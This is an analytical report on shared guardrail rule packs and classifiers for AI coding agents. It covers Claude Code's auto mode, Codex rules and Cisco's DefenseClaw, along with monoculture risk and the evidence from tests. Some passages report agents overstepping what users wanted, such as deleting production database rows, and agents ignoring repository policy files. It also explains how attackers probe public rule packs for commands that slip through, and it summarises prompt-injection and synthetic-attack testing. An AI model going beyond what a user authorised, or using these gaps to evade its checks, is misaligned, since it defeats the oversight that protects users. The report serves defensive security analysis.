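# Shared default guardrails for AI agents: common blind spots and supply-chain risk

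## What shared guardrail defaults are and how sharing changes risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and other software carries them out. A guardrail is a check outside the model's reasoning that allows or blocks an input, output or action, or escalates it by handing the decision to a person or another program. Many users rely on guardrails that someone else wrote. They either use a shared default, which is a rule set that applies to many users unless they change it, or install a rule pack, which is a set of guardrail rules published as a unit. The vendor, project or maintainer behind the rules is the users' upstream, and a registry is the public catalogue from which they install rule packs.

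This kind of sharing creates a monoculture, in which many systems rely on the same component and one flaw affects them all. Computer security specialists have debated how dangerous that is since at least 2003. The danger for guardrails depends on what kind of rule people share, how it fails, and whether anyone is trying to make it fail.

### One command on its way through a guardrail

Suppose a coding agent finishes an edit and proposes the command `npm test && git push`, which runs the project's tests and, if they pass, uploads the code to a shared server. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can only propose the command, and the surrounding program decides whether to run it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or organisation has set to run at this point. A hook can deny the command, but even if it approves,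 the program still checks the deny and ask rules.

Next the program splits the line at the `&&` and compares each half with the patterns in its rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, which require a person's confirmation, then allow rules. If the user has allowed `npm test` and denied `git push`, the deny rule blocks the whole line. A narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule. If no rule applies, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt.

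Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule matches the opening words of a command and sets a decision of allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, the strictest applies. Codex splits simple chains of commands into parts before applying the rules, but treats a script that contains variables or redirections as a single item. A rule pack can also behave differently when moved to another product. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order deny, allow, ask, so a command that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would run without approval under Docker's order, whereas Claude Code would ask first.

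All of these are pattern rules. They are fast and predictable, and anyone can read them, but they match text without evaluating its purpose. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the rule will not match the same program invoked in another form.

A model-based classifier is meant to assess the action itself. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar setup, where a separate reviewer agent takes over approvals when the main agent needs to leave its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. A classifier can catch a dangerous command that no pattern lists, but it can also miss one that a pattern would have caught every time.

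Developers also write prose instructions in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads as part of its context. These instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program permits. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". They are therefore not guardrails by the definition above, although people publish and copy them in the same way.

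*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 written instructions against the code changes that agents made under them. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable change and 37.3% in none. The real split is probably less sharp, because half the instructions had three or fewer applicable changes, and about three in ten of the measuring scripts did not faithfully test their instruction. Most of the instructions concerned coding conventions, and only 18 were about security.

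There is less evidence on whether agents follow instructions to hold back, and it is less encouraging. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents worked in repositories, some of which had policies requiring AI tools to refuse the task or hand it to a human. Without extra prompting, the agents never complied with either rule. One reason is that they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Loading the file automatically would at least solve that problem.

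Two further studies examine written instructions and enforced limits. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares a system that enforced a cap on agent iterations with one that only stated its limit of 30 in the prompt. The enforced system stayed within its cap, while one phase of the prompted system ran for 67 iterations. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) placed a filter that used no model between three coding agents and a mock service. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without a rules file and 2 with one, and the filter blocked them all. The experiment was small, and because of a scripting error Dhuri never observed agents that had the rules file but no filter, so it is stronger evidence that filters work than that rules files have no effect.

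### Who publishes shared rules, and why people take them

The most widely used rules come built into vendors' products. Claude Code, for example, has a built-in list of read-only commands that run without a prompt. Users cannot edit the list, but they can add an ask or deny rule on top of it. An override is a local setting like this that adds to, replaces or makes an exception to a shared rule. A suppression is an override that silences a rule in one place without removing it from the pack. Vendors also publish example rules. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes some from the company's own configuration. Inside a company, one team can give every developer the same rules by committing a settings file to the code repository. Individual developers also post their rule files for strangers to copy.

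The best reason to use someone else's rules is that good ones are hard to write. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict a download tool to GitHub addresses. The rule looks sensible, but it fails to match if the command puts an option before the address or uses a different protocol. An experienced maintainer is more likely than a newcomer to avoid this mistake, and it takes much less work for one maintainer to write the rule carefully than for a thousand users to each write their own.

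Sharing also pools experience. If one user of a pack reports a harmful command that slipped through, the upstream can write a rule and every other user can have it the same day. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis applied this idea to ordinary software in *Application Communities*, a design in which identical copies of a program watch for faults and attacks together and alert one another. *AgentGuard* (2026) does something similar with recorded agent failures. Its method condensed 461 of them, more than most single users would accumulate, into 15 rules, which the system loads by category before the agent uses its tools.

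### Four ways a shared rule set fails

A *common gap* is a harmful action that no rule in the set covers. It leaves every user exposed from the day they install the set. The result is a *correlated miss*, a harmful action that several guardrails, or several users of one guardrail, together fail to stop more often than chance predicts.

A *faulty update* is an honest mistake by the upstream. The new version might let through something the old one blocked, or block so much ordinary work that users switch the guardrail off. The damage spreads as fast as systems install the update. The upstream can limit it with a staged rollout, sending the update to a small share of systems first and to the rest only if nothing breaks.

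In a *poisoned release*, an attacker alters a version of the pack and delivers it through the normal channel. This breaks the assumption that whatever arrives under the maintainer's name is what the maintainer meant to publish. Users can check part of that assumption with a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a release was built, but they still have to read the rules to know what they do.

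A *stale copy* is an old version that lacks later fixes. It can arise from neglect or from following instructions. OpenAI tells users who want to customise the auto-review policy to copy the whole default wording first and then edit it, so somebody has to add later improvements by hand. A rule can also go stale without being copied, when the tool or threat it was written for changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, kept a ledger of 118 agent failures in a personal repository and classed 48 of them as stale documentation, though 35 of those were found on a single audit day. When he replayed five old failures on a newer model, the agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even with its fix removed. The evidence comes from one person's repository with three runs per condition, but it suggests that rule sets accumulate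 obsolete rules as well as lacking ones they need.

Installing every update immediately closes gaps quickly, but it also lets in faulty and poisoned releases as fast as possible. Pinning an installation to one exact version or content hash keeps bad releases out, but the installation eventually becomes outdated.

### The arithmetic of sharing

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, each faces one harmful command, and any given rule set has a 1% chance of missing it. If every deployment has its own rules and the misses are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. The number of failures would almost always be between 1 and 20.

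If all 1,000 use the same rule set, there is a 99% chance that it covers the command and none fail, and a 1% chance that it does not and all 1,000 fail. The mean is still 10 failures, but the standard deviation is about 99.5.

Arrangements in between are possible. Bradner (2004) observed that if an organisation's machines ran operating systems from ten unrelated vendors, one flaw would put only about 10% of them at risk, though he added that finding more than three would be nearly impossible in practice. The middle row shows the same calculation for ten unrelated guardrail packs with 100 users each.

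| Arrangement | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent rule sets | 10 | 3.1 | 0.004% |
| 10 independent packs, 100 users each | 10 | 31 | 90% |
| 1 shared pack | 10 | 99.5 | 99% |

The arrangements make no difference to an individual user, whose chance of failure is 1% in every row. They matter to whoever has to deal with all the failures. If 1,000 simultaneous incidents do exactly 100 times as much harm as 10, the arrangements are equally good on average. They usually do more than that, because response teams run out of people and one compromised system can help an attacker reach the next. Sharing also has an advantage, because a gap that everyone shares needs only one fix.

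Deployments with separately written rules are also not fully independent, because the people who write them read the same tutorials and overlook the same awkward commands. The realistic comparison is therefore between partial and complete correlation. If the correlation between any two deployments' misses is *c*, the variance of the total number of misses is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*], where *n* is the number of deployments and *p* is the chance that each one misses. With *n* = 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

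Correlation matters just as much when one deployment puts two guardrails in series, so that a harmful command has to get past both. Two independent checks that each miss 1% would together miss one command in 10,000. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out why that figure is usually too hopeful, using a model by Eckhardt and Lee from the study of fault-tolerant software. Ghanem applies it to a builder of code and its checker, and the algebra is the same for two guardrails. Let *b*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) be the chances that each one misses command *x*. The joint miss rate is then

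E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

the product of the separate rates plus their covariance. Suppose one command in ten is hard, each guardrail misses a hard command 10% of the time, and neither ever misses an easy one. Each still has an overall miss rate of 1%. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times what independence predicts. Ghanem proposes measuring exactly this ratio of observed to predicted joint misses, where 1 means independence and anything higher means correlated failure.

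For model-based classifiers, the ratio may be well above 1 even across vendors. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. The study used benchmark questions rather than shell commands, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it is a reason to doubt that a second classifier's judgments are independent of the first's.

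### When the attacker can study the rules

Attackers choose harmful commands deliberately, unlike the accidental cases considered so far. Anyone can download a public rule pack and test commands against it in private until one gets through. Keeping the rules secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can usually install the product and experiment. Once found, a command that gets past a shared rule set works against every user, whereas someone attacking 1,000 different private rule sets has to probe each one and risks detection each time. When there is an attacker, sharing therefore increases both the expected number of failures and the spread around it.

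Pooled expertise and reporting work in the opposite direction. Let *p* be the chance that a deployment's own rules miss a harmful command, and *s* the corresponding chance for the shared pack before anyone studies it. Advance study multiplies *s* by a factor *a*. A report and a fix limit the damage to a fraction *f* of the deployments. Finally, let *r* be the average share of deployments that faulty and poisoned releases cost, a risk that home-made rules do not carry. Sharing gives fewer expected failures when

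*a* · *f* · *s* + *r* < *p*.

In an invented example of the condition, home-made rules miss 1% and the shared pack misses 0.2%. Advance study triples the pack's miss chance to 0.6%, fixes arrive in time to spare half the deployments, which reduces that to 0.3%, and bad releases add 0.1%. The left side is then 0.4%, or four expected failures per 1,000 deployments, compared with ten for home-made rules. If study multiplied the miss chance by ten instead of three, the shared pack would have eleven expected failures, and sharing would be slightly worse. Sharing would also be worse in the original case if each failure in a mass incident did three times the harm of an isolated one, because the four failures would do as much harm as twelve isolated ones.

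A pack therefore needs to be much better than its users' own rules. It has to keep *f* small, which requires fast reporting and users who install the fixes. A popular pack with a slow or absent maintainer attracts attackers but offers its users little benefit in return.

### The monoculture debate in computer security

The classic case against sharing is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then accounted for 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* argues that redundancy, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults but does little against cascade failure, in which an attack spreads from machine to machine, because more computers with the same flaw are just more targets. The Slammer and Nimda worms spread quickly because what they would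 find on the next machine was easy to predict. The report presents diversification as the primary defence against cascades and concludes that governments should help to "break the monoculture".

Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and other defences, so the Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is also expensive, and one system that experts have locked down can be far safer than two that amateurs configured. Two or three alternatives also provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in the farming analogy. An organisation that runs several systems may be worse off, because an attacker needs to beat only the weakest. That last objection applies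 to different rule packs on different machines, but not to two guardrails in series on one machine, where the attacker has to beat both.

A more systematic answer came out of a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Bruce Schneier) convened a workshop on the plan in 2007. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes attacks by what they exploit:

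- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the person who set the system up. A monoculture helps here, since experts can get one configuration right.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse.
- Trust attacks exploit misplaced trust between machines. Diversity can make these worse, because each different machine offers another way in.

The participants believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness at the time but had no data to confirm it. They expected attackers to move on to technology and trust attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. They recommended going ahead with the monoculture and adding artificial diversity. For instance, each computer could arrange its memory differently at random, so that an attack tuned to one machine would crash on the next. Birman and Schneider (2009) called the same combination "a very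 sensible defense" in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*.

Only half of that advice transfers easily to guardrails. A shared default does protect users from their own badly written patterns, the equivalent of configuration mistakes. But randomising a rule pack, unlike randomising a program's memory, would change its function, because it would change which commands the pack stops. Schneider noted the same limit for attacks that exploit the meaning of an interface, where artificial diversity was not an option. Diversity in guardrails has to come from rules or methods that really differ, which somebody has to write and maintain.

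Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attacker or a sudden shock. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators. This is because the firm that picks second has to take the algorithm's second choice when the ranking is shared, whereas its own evaluator would rank the candidates independently and often have a first choice who is still available.

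The mechanism depends on competition for the same candidates, and guardrails do not compete, because one deployment's decision to block a command takes nothing away from another. The gap between individual and collective interest does carry over. It also appeared in the arithmetic, where no single user had a reason to mind the spread. Even in hiring, the damage may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of algorithmic monoculture.

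## Claude Code's auto mode: default rules set by the vendor

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user about any command that no permission rule covered. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier checks those commands against prose rules that Anthropic wrote. Anyone who has not chosen another mode relies on those rules.

Anthropic's tests give good evidence that the classifier stops dangerous commands more often than people do when they click through prompts. They give much weaker evidence about how it compares with careful reviewers, and slight evidence that people and the classifier overlook the same commands.

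### From a tool call to a decision

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when the user has no rule about an action, Claude Code approves it if it is read-only or edits a file inside the working directory, apart from edits to certain protected paths. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mostly network requests and shell commands such as `git push`. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

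Auto mode suspends any of the user's allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because otherwise the most damaging commands would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, and they can let through an argument that the user did not foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that closes this gap by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds some delay.

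Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't. It also receives no tool results, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. These omissions sometimes leave the classifier without relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

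The decision has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flags suspect actions, and a slower stage then reasons about only those. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. By using both stages, Anthropic has chosen for all its users to accept more harmful actions in exchange for fewer interruptions.

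Users can change the rules about what to trust, block and exempt, but not the template around those rules, which tells the classifier how to work out what an action does and whether the user authorised it. Installations also share the same classifier model by default. Local rules can fill a gap in the shared ones, but a mistake in how the classifier interprets actions affects customised and uncustomised installations alike.

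### What the default rules trust and block

By default, auto mode treats only the working directory and the code repository's configured remotes (the servers it exchanges code with) as trusted. It treats a company's other repositories, storage buckets and internal domains as external until someone lists them. The rules are written in ordinary English, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduced several of them on the day of the launch. One covers deleting remote branches and force-pushing, which overwrites the history on a shared server.

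A user can lift most blocks by naming the exact action, but not the block on sending private data outside. To authorise a force-push, for example, the user has to ask for something like "force-push this branch", because "clean up the repo" is not specific enough.

Auto mode launched with more than twenty block rules covering four kinds of behaviour: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on untrusted material, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The documentation now lists about 45 kinds of blocked action. Version 2.1.257, for example, added blocks on requesting the host machine's credentials and scanning neighbouring containers. Users get such additions automatically when they update.

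An update can also loosen a rule, as happened with `git push`. The rules that Willison reproduced in March 2026 blocked pushes directly to a repository's main branch because they bypass review. Later versions allowed routine pushes there. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the defaults from version 2.1.211 allow pushes to any branch of the working repository unless the branch's name marks it as a deployment target, though the content of the push must still pass the other rules. A team that relied on the March rule to keep agents off its main branch would have lost that protection through an ordinary update. To restore a checkpoint, it would have to write its own ask rule or protect the branch on the server.

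From the start, the default rules have allowed the agent to install packages that the project already declares as dependencies. Willison pointed out that they would not stop an attack through an unpinned dependency, like the one that morning on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. The vendor probably left this gap deliberately, because an agent that asked before every routine installation would be tiresome to use.

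Willison objects more broadly that model-based protection is not deterministic, so the same attack may fail once and succeed later. He prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. This is a good argument for adding a sandbox but a weaker one against auto mode, since Claude Code can use both. A sandbox also cannot distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions among the files it allows the agent to delete.

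### How auto mode became the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records its general release on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Existing user and organisation defaults stayed in place, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), although some users saw a one-time offer to switch.

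Enterprise customers, and people using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, at first had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic extended the default to interactive sessions on third-party cloud providers on 25 September, and to every plan and provider on 28 September. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose latest edition was checked against the software as of 12 November, confirms that auto mode is the starting mode on every plan. Organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode.

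On 29 September Anthropic switched some unattended runs to auto mode. These were runs on third-party providers or with usage reporting turned off, where nobody had set a mode. On 16 October it switched them back to manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless a rule or script approves it. An unattended script could have had different permissions for those 17 days without its owner changing anything. In late October Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

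### The evidence for the default

Anthropic's case starts with the finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most prompts concern harmless commands, which a perfect reviewer would also approve, so the 97% rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing whether they notice dangerous commands required showing them some.

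A research vendor working for Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

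The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the setting limits what can be concluded from it. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and a bad command could not harm them. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The design probably overstates the classifier's performance as well. The classifier is usually weakest when the user has said something that resembles permission, and a substituted command is unlikely to match anything the user has requested.

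Even so, testers missed 7.8 times as many commands as the classifier did. An attacker who studied the default rules would have to raise the classifier's miss rate almost eightfold to make it miss more commands, on average, than these testers.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

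These are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% for manual mode and 0.072% for auto mode. Auto mode has the higher overall rate whenever its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. Users at that time also chose whether to use auto mode, and they may have chosen it for safer work. Auto mode may reduce serious harm, but this comparison cannot establish that it does.

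Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

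Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the fix generalises. The new misses show that a change can lower the average miss rate and still open a gap. Apollo built the attacks to defeat the classifier, so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary work.

Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks switched off. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable without a reviewer, and its Auto-review mode cut successful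 attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly after the test.

The least favourable figure Anthropic reports is a 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and the result comes from an early version that ran on an older model. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and acknowledges that it may be a step back for anyone who actually checks each command.

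*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing with much worse results, in which the classifier's miss rate reached 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. File edits inside the project, for instance, never go to the classifier.

A miss rate also depends on what the testers count as harmful. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) counts an action as out of scope if it touches any target the task did not authorise, even if most people would not call the command dangerous. A classifier built to block destructive or irreversible actions will miss many more actions under a standard like this than in a test made of clearly dangerous commands. The published miss rates, from 7% to 81%, therefore do not all measure the same thing.

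### What people and the classifier both missed

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. These two counts and the two totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
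| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5.2%). If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, these shares would be equal, and both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (116 × 910 / 1,053) instead of the actual 110.

Ghanem's ratio of observed to predicted joint misses is therefore 1.10, close to the value of 1 expected if the misses were independent. But the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 here, because joint misses cannot outnumber the classifier's 116 misses. When one of two checks misses almost everything, the ratio stays near 1 however strongly the misses coincide, so comparing the catch rates of 14.6% and 5.2% is more informative.

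If the trials were independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Testers stopped 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but the expected number was about 16, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Tiredness does not explain the pattern either, since long sessions affected the testers but not the classifier. More likely, some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the classifier.

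Anthropic does not say how many distinct commands the vendor used. If there were only ten, each would have gone to about 105 testers, and a single command that the classifier allowed every time would account for most of its 116 misses. The 5.2% would then mainly reflect how harmless that one command looked. If there were several hundred, the same table would be much stronger evidence of correlated misses in general. A breakdown by command would show whether a few commands caused most of the misses.

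Whatever the cause, these testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have cut the share getting through from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their misses had been independent of each other, the share would have fallen to 9.5%. An attentive reviewer who saw only a few risky requests might add much more, but the study did not test that.

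### What users write for themselves

A shared default should also be compared with the rules people write without it. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run almost any command.

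Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about half did. Broad permissions were common either way, and the share of users with handwritten shell rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

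Sixty-two percent of users had run Claude Code with permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Written instructions do little to make up for this. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 agent instruction files, of which only 14.8% mentioned security.

This is the strongest evidence that the alternative to a shared default is often worse. Some users write careful, tailored rules, but many others write one line that switches off most of the protection. For them, auto mode replaces a permission that stops almost nothing with a classifier that misses some things, and the added protection outweighs their exposure to Anthropic's mistakes.

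These users wrote their rules while manual mode was interrupting them dozens of times a day, and a broad allow rule is the quickest way to stop that, so the figures aren't evidence that they can't write good rules. The figures also don't cover organisations whose security staff maintain deny rules and a sandbox. Those organisations gain less from Anthropic's defaults, but they can use both by keeping their own deny rules in front of the classifier.

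## Community rule packs and open guard models for agents

Users who want more than a vendor's defaults can install rule packs from other companies or from volunteers. They can also download an open guard model, a classifier that anyone can run to flag unsafe text. The rule projects publish little evidence about how many harmful actions their rules stop. According to their documentation, the agent usually continues when no rule covers a command or when a rule fails to load.

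### What DefenseClaw's packs contain

Cisco built DefenseClaw, an open-source set of checks, for a personal AI agent called OpenClaw, but it also works with Claude Code and Codex. Its repository dates from March 2026. By 18 May it had 663 stars and 107 forks, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, so they don't show how many agents DefenseClaw guards. One known user is Cisco, which describes in *Securing Agentic AI at Enterprise Scale* (2026) how DefenseClaw helps protect CIRCUIT, its internal AI platform.

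A DefenseClaw pack is a directory of text files. Most hold rules, and the others hold prompts for an optional language-model judge, suppressions and a list of sensitive tools. Each rule consists mainly of a regular expression (a text pattern), a severity from low to critical, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cisco lists 128 rules in the default pack:

| Category | What the rules look for | Rules | Critical | High |
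|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Disk formatting, remote-control shells, downloads run unseen | 26 | 11 | 10 |
| Secrets | Passwords, keys and access tokens | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Trust exploits | Phrases typical of prompt injection | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| Command and control | Services that often receive stolen data, cloud credential addresses | 18 | 6 | 10 |
| Sensitive paths | Files that hold credentials or system settings | 17 | 2 | 12 |
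| Enterprise data | Card numbers, medical records, other personal data | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Cognitive files | The agent's own identity, memory and instruction files | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | 128 | 46 | 67 |

The remaining 15 rules have medium or low severity. DefenseClaw decides whether to block by comparing a finding's severity with a threshold, and the documented thresholds don't take confidence into account. The rule for opening the SSH directory, where login keys are kept, has high severity and a confidence of 0.95. The rule for California driving licence numbers also has high severity, but its confidence is 0.40. Cisco evidently expects many false alarms from the licence rule, yet under these thresholds DefenseClaw treats a match the same as one from the SSH rule.

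Some rules also match ordinary work. Access to Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, is a high-severity finding. An attacker might want to alter that file, but developers also ask their agents to update it.

### How the three packs differ

Cisco publishes a permissive, a default and a strict pack, and its documentation gives conflicting accounts of how they differ. The rule reference describes the strict pack as having extra rules and the permissive pack as a subset of the default. But it also lists 128 rules in each pack, with each category the same size across packs. According to Cisco's *Defaults*, the packs share the same families of rules, and the strict one has tighter patterns. Only this second account is consistent with the equal counts.

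The count may also be incomplete. It shows no rules for the file `local-patterns`, although Cisco's *Policies* describes patterns in that file for prompt injection, secrets and personal data. The example of the file in *Policies* has a different layout from the other rule files. If the count covers only the usual layout, the packs could differ in `local-patterns` and still have equal totals.

*Defaults* also lists differences in the judge's thresholds and in the suppressions, but these probably have little effect on a fresh installation. The judge is off until the user enables it, and Cisco's *Suppressions* says that suppressions act on the judge's findings, not on every pattern match. A new user who switches from the default pack to the strict one would therefore notice only the tighter patterns and a longer list of sensitive tools.

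The larger differences come from a separate policy file, which has its own permissive, default and strict versions. Selecting the strict pack does not select the strict policy, so a user who changes only the pack keeps the default blocking threshold. The third row of this table applies each policy's threshold to the severities in the rule reference, assuming those severities are the same in every pack.

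| Policy setting | Permissive | Default | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest severity that blocks | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Lowest severity that raises an alert | High | Medium | Low |
| Rules severe enough to block | 46 | 46 | 122 |
| High-severity finding in a newly installed skill | Allow | Block and quarantine | Block and quarantine |
| Human approval of risky actions | Off | Off | On, from high severity |

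The default column is uncertain, because Cisco's *Tuning* gives the default threshold as high instead of critical. That would raise the number of blocking rules from 46 to 113. The 67 additional rules cover actions such as opening the SSH directory or printing all environment variables, which often contain passwords. DefenseClaw either stops these actions or only records them, depending on which page matches the installed version.

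*Defaults* also recommends the permissive settings for a trial period because "nothing blocks", but with a threshold of critical, a critical finding should still block. *Tuning* describes a safer trial in which the guardrail runs in observe mode, recording alerts and enforcing nothing. To find out what their installation does, operators would have to compare the pack directories on disk and try a few harmless commands that ought to trigger a rule.

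### When a rule fails to load

DefenseClaw reads the user's chosen pack first. If a file is missing or corrupt, it uses a copy of the default rules embedded in the program. A damaged file therefore doesn't leave the agent unguarded, but a user of the strict pack may end up with some default rules. An organisation's own custom file presumably has no embedded copy.

Smaller errors have no such backup. Cisco's *Writing rules* explains that the program skips any rule file not marked as version 1. If a pattern is invalid, the program logs a warning and continues, but the rule never matches anything. Cisco provides no tool for checking a pack before use.

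A rule copied from another project could easily fail this way. captain-hook's *Command safety*, a guide to writing hooks in Python, includes the pattern `--force(?!-)`, which matches the force-push option but not a safer option whose name begins with the same word. The pattern distinguishes them using look-ahead, a check on the next character. DefenseClaw uses Go's standard pattern-matching library, which doesn't support look-ahead, so a rule with this pattern would look correct in a DefenseClaw pack but do nothing.

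DefenseClaw's hooks also fail open by default, so the agent continues if a hook returns a malformed response. Cisco's reason is that such an error shouldn't stop the agent. This is defensible for one user, who briefly loses a check. But if a faulty update caused the same error everywhere, every installation that kept the default would lose the check at the same time.

### Registries, hooks and translated prose

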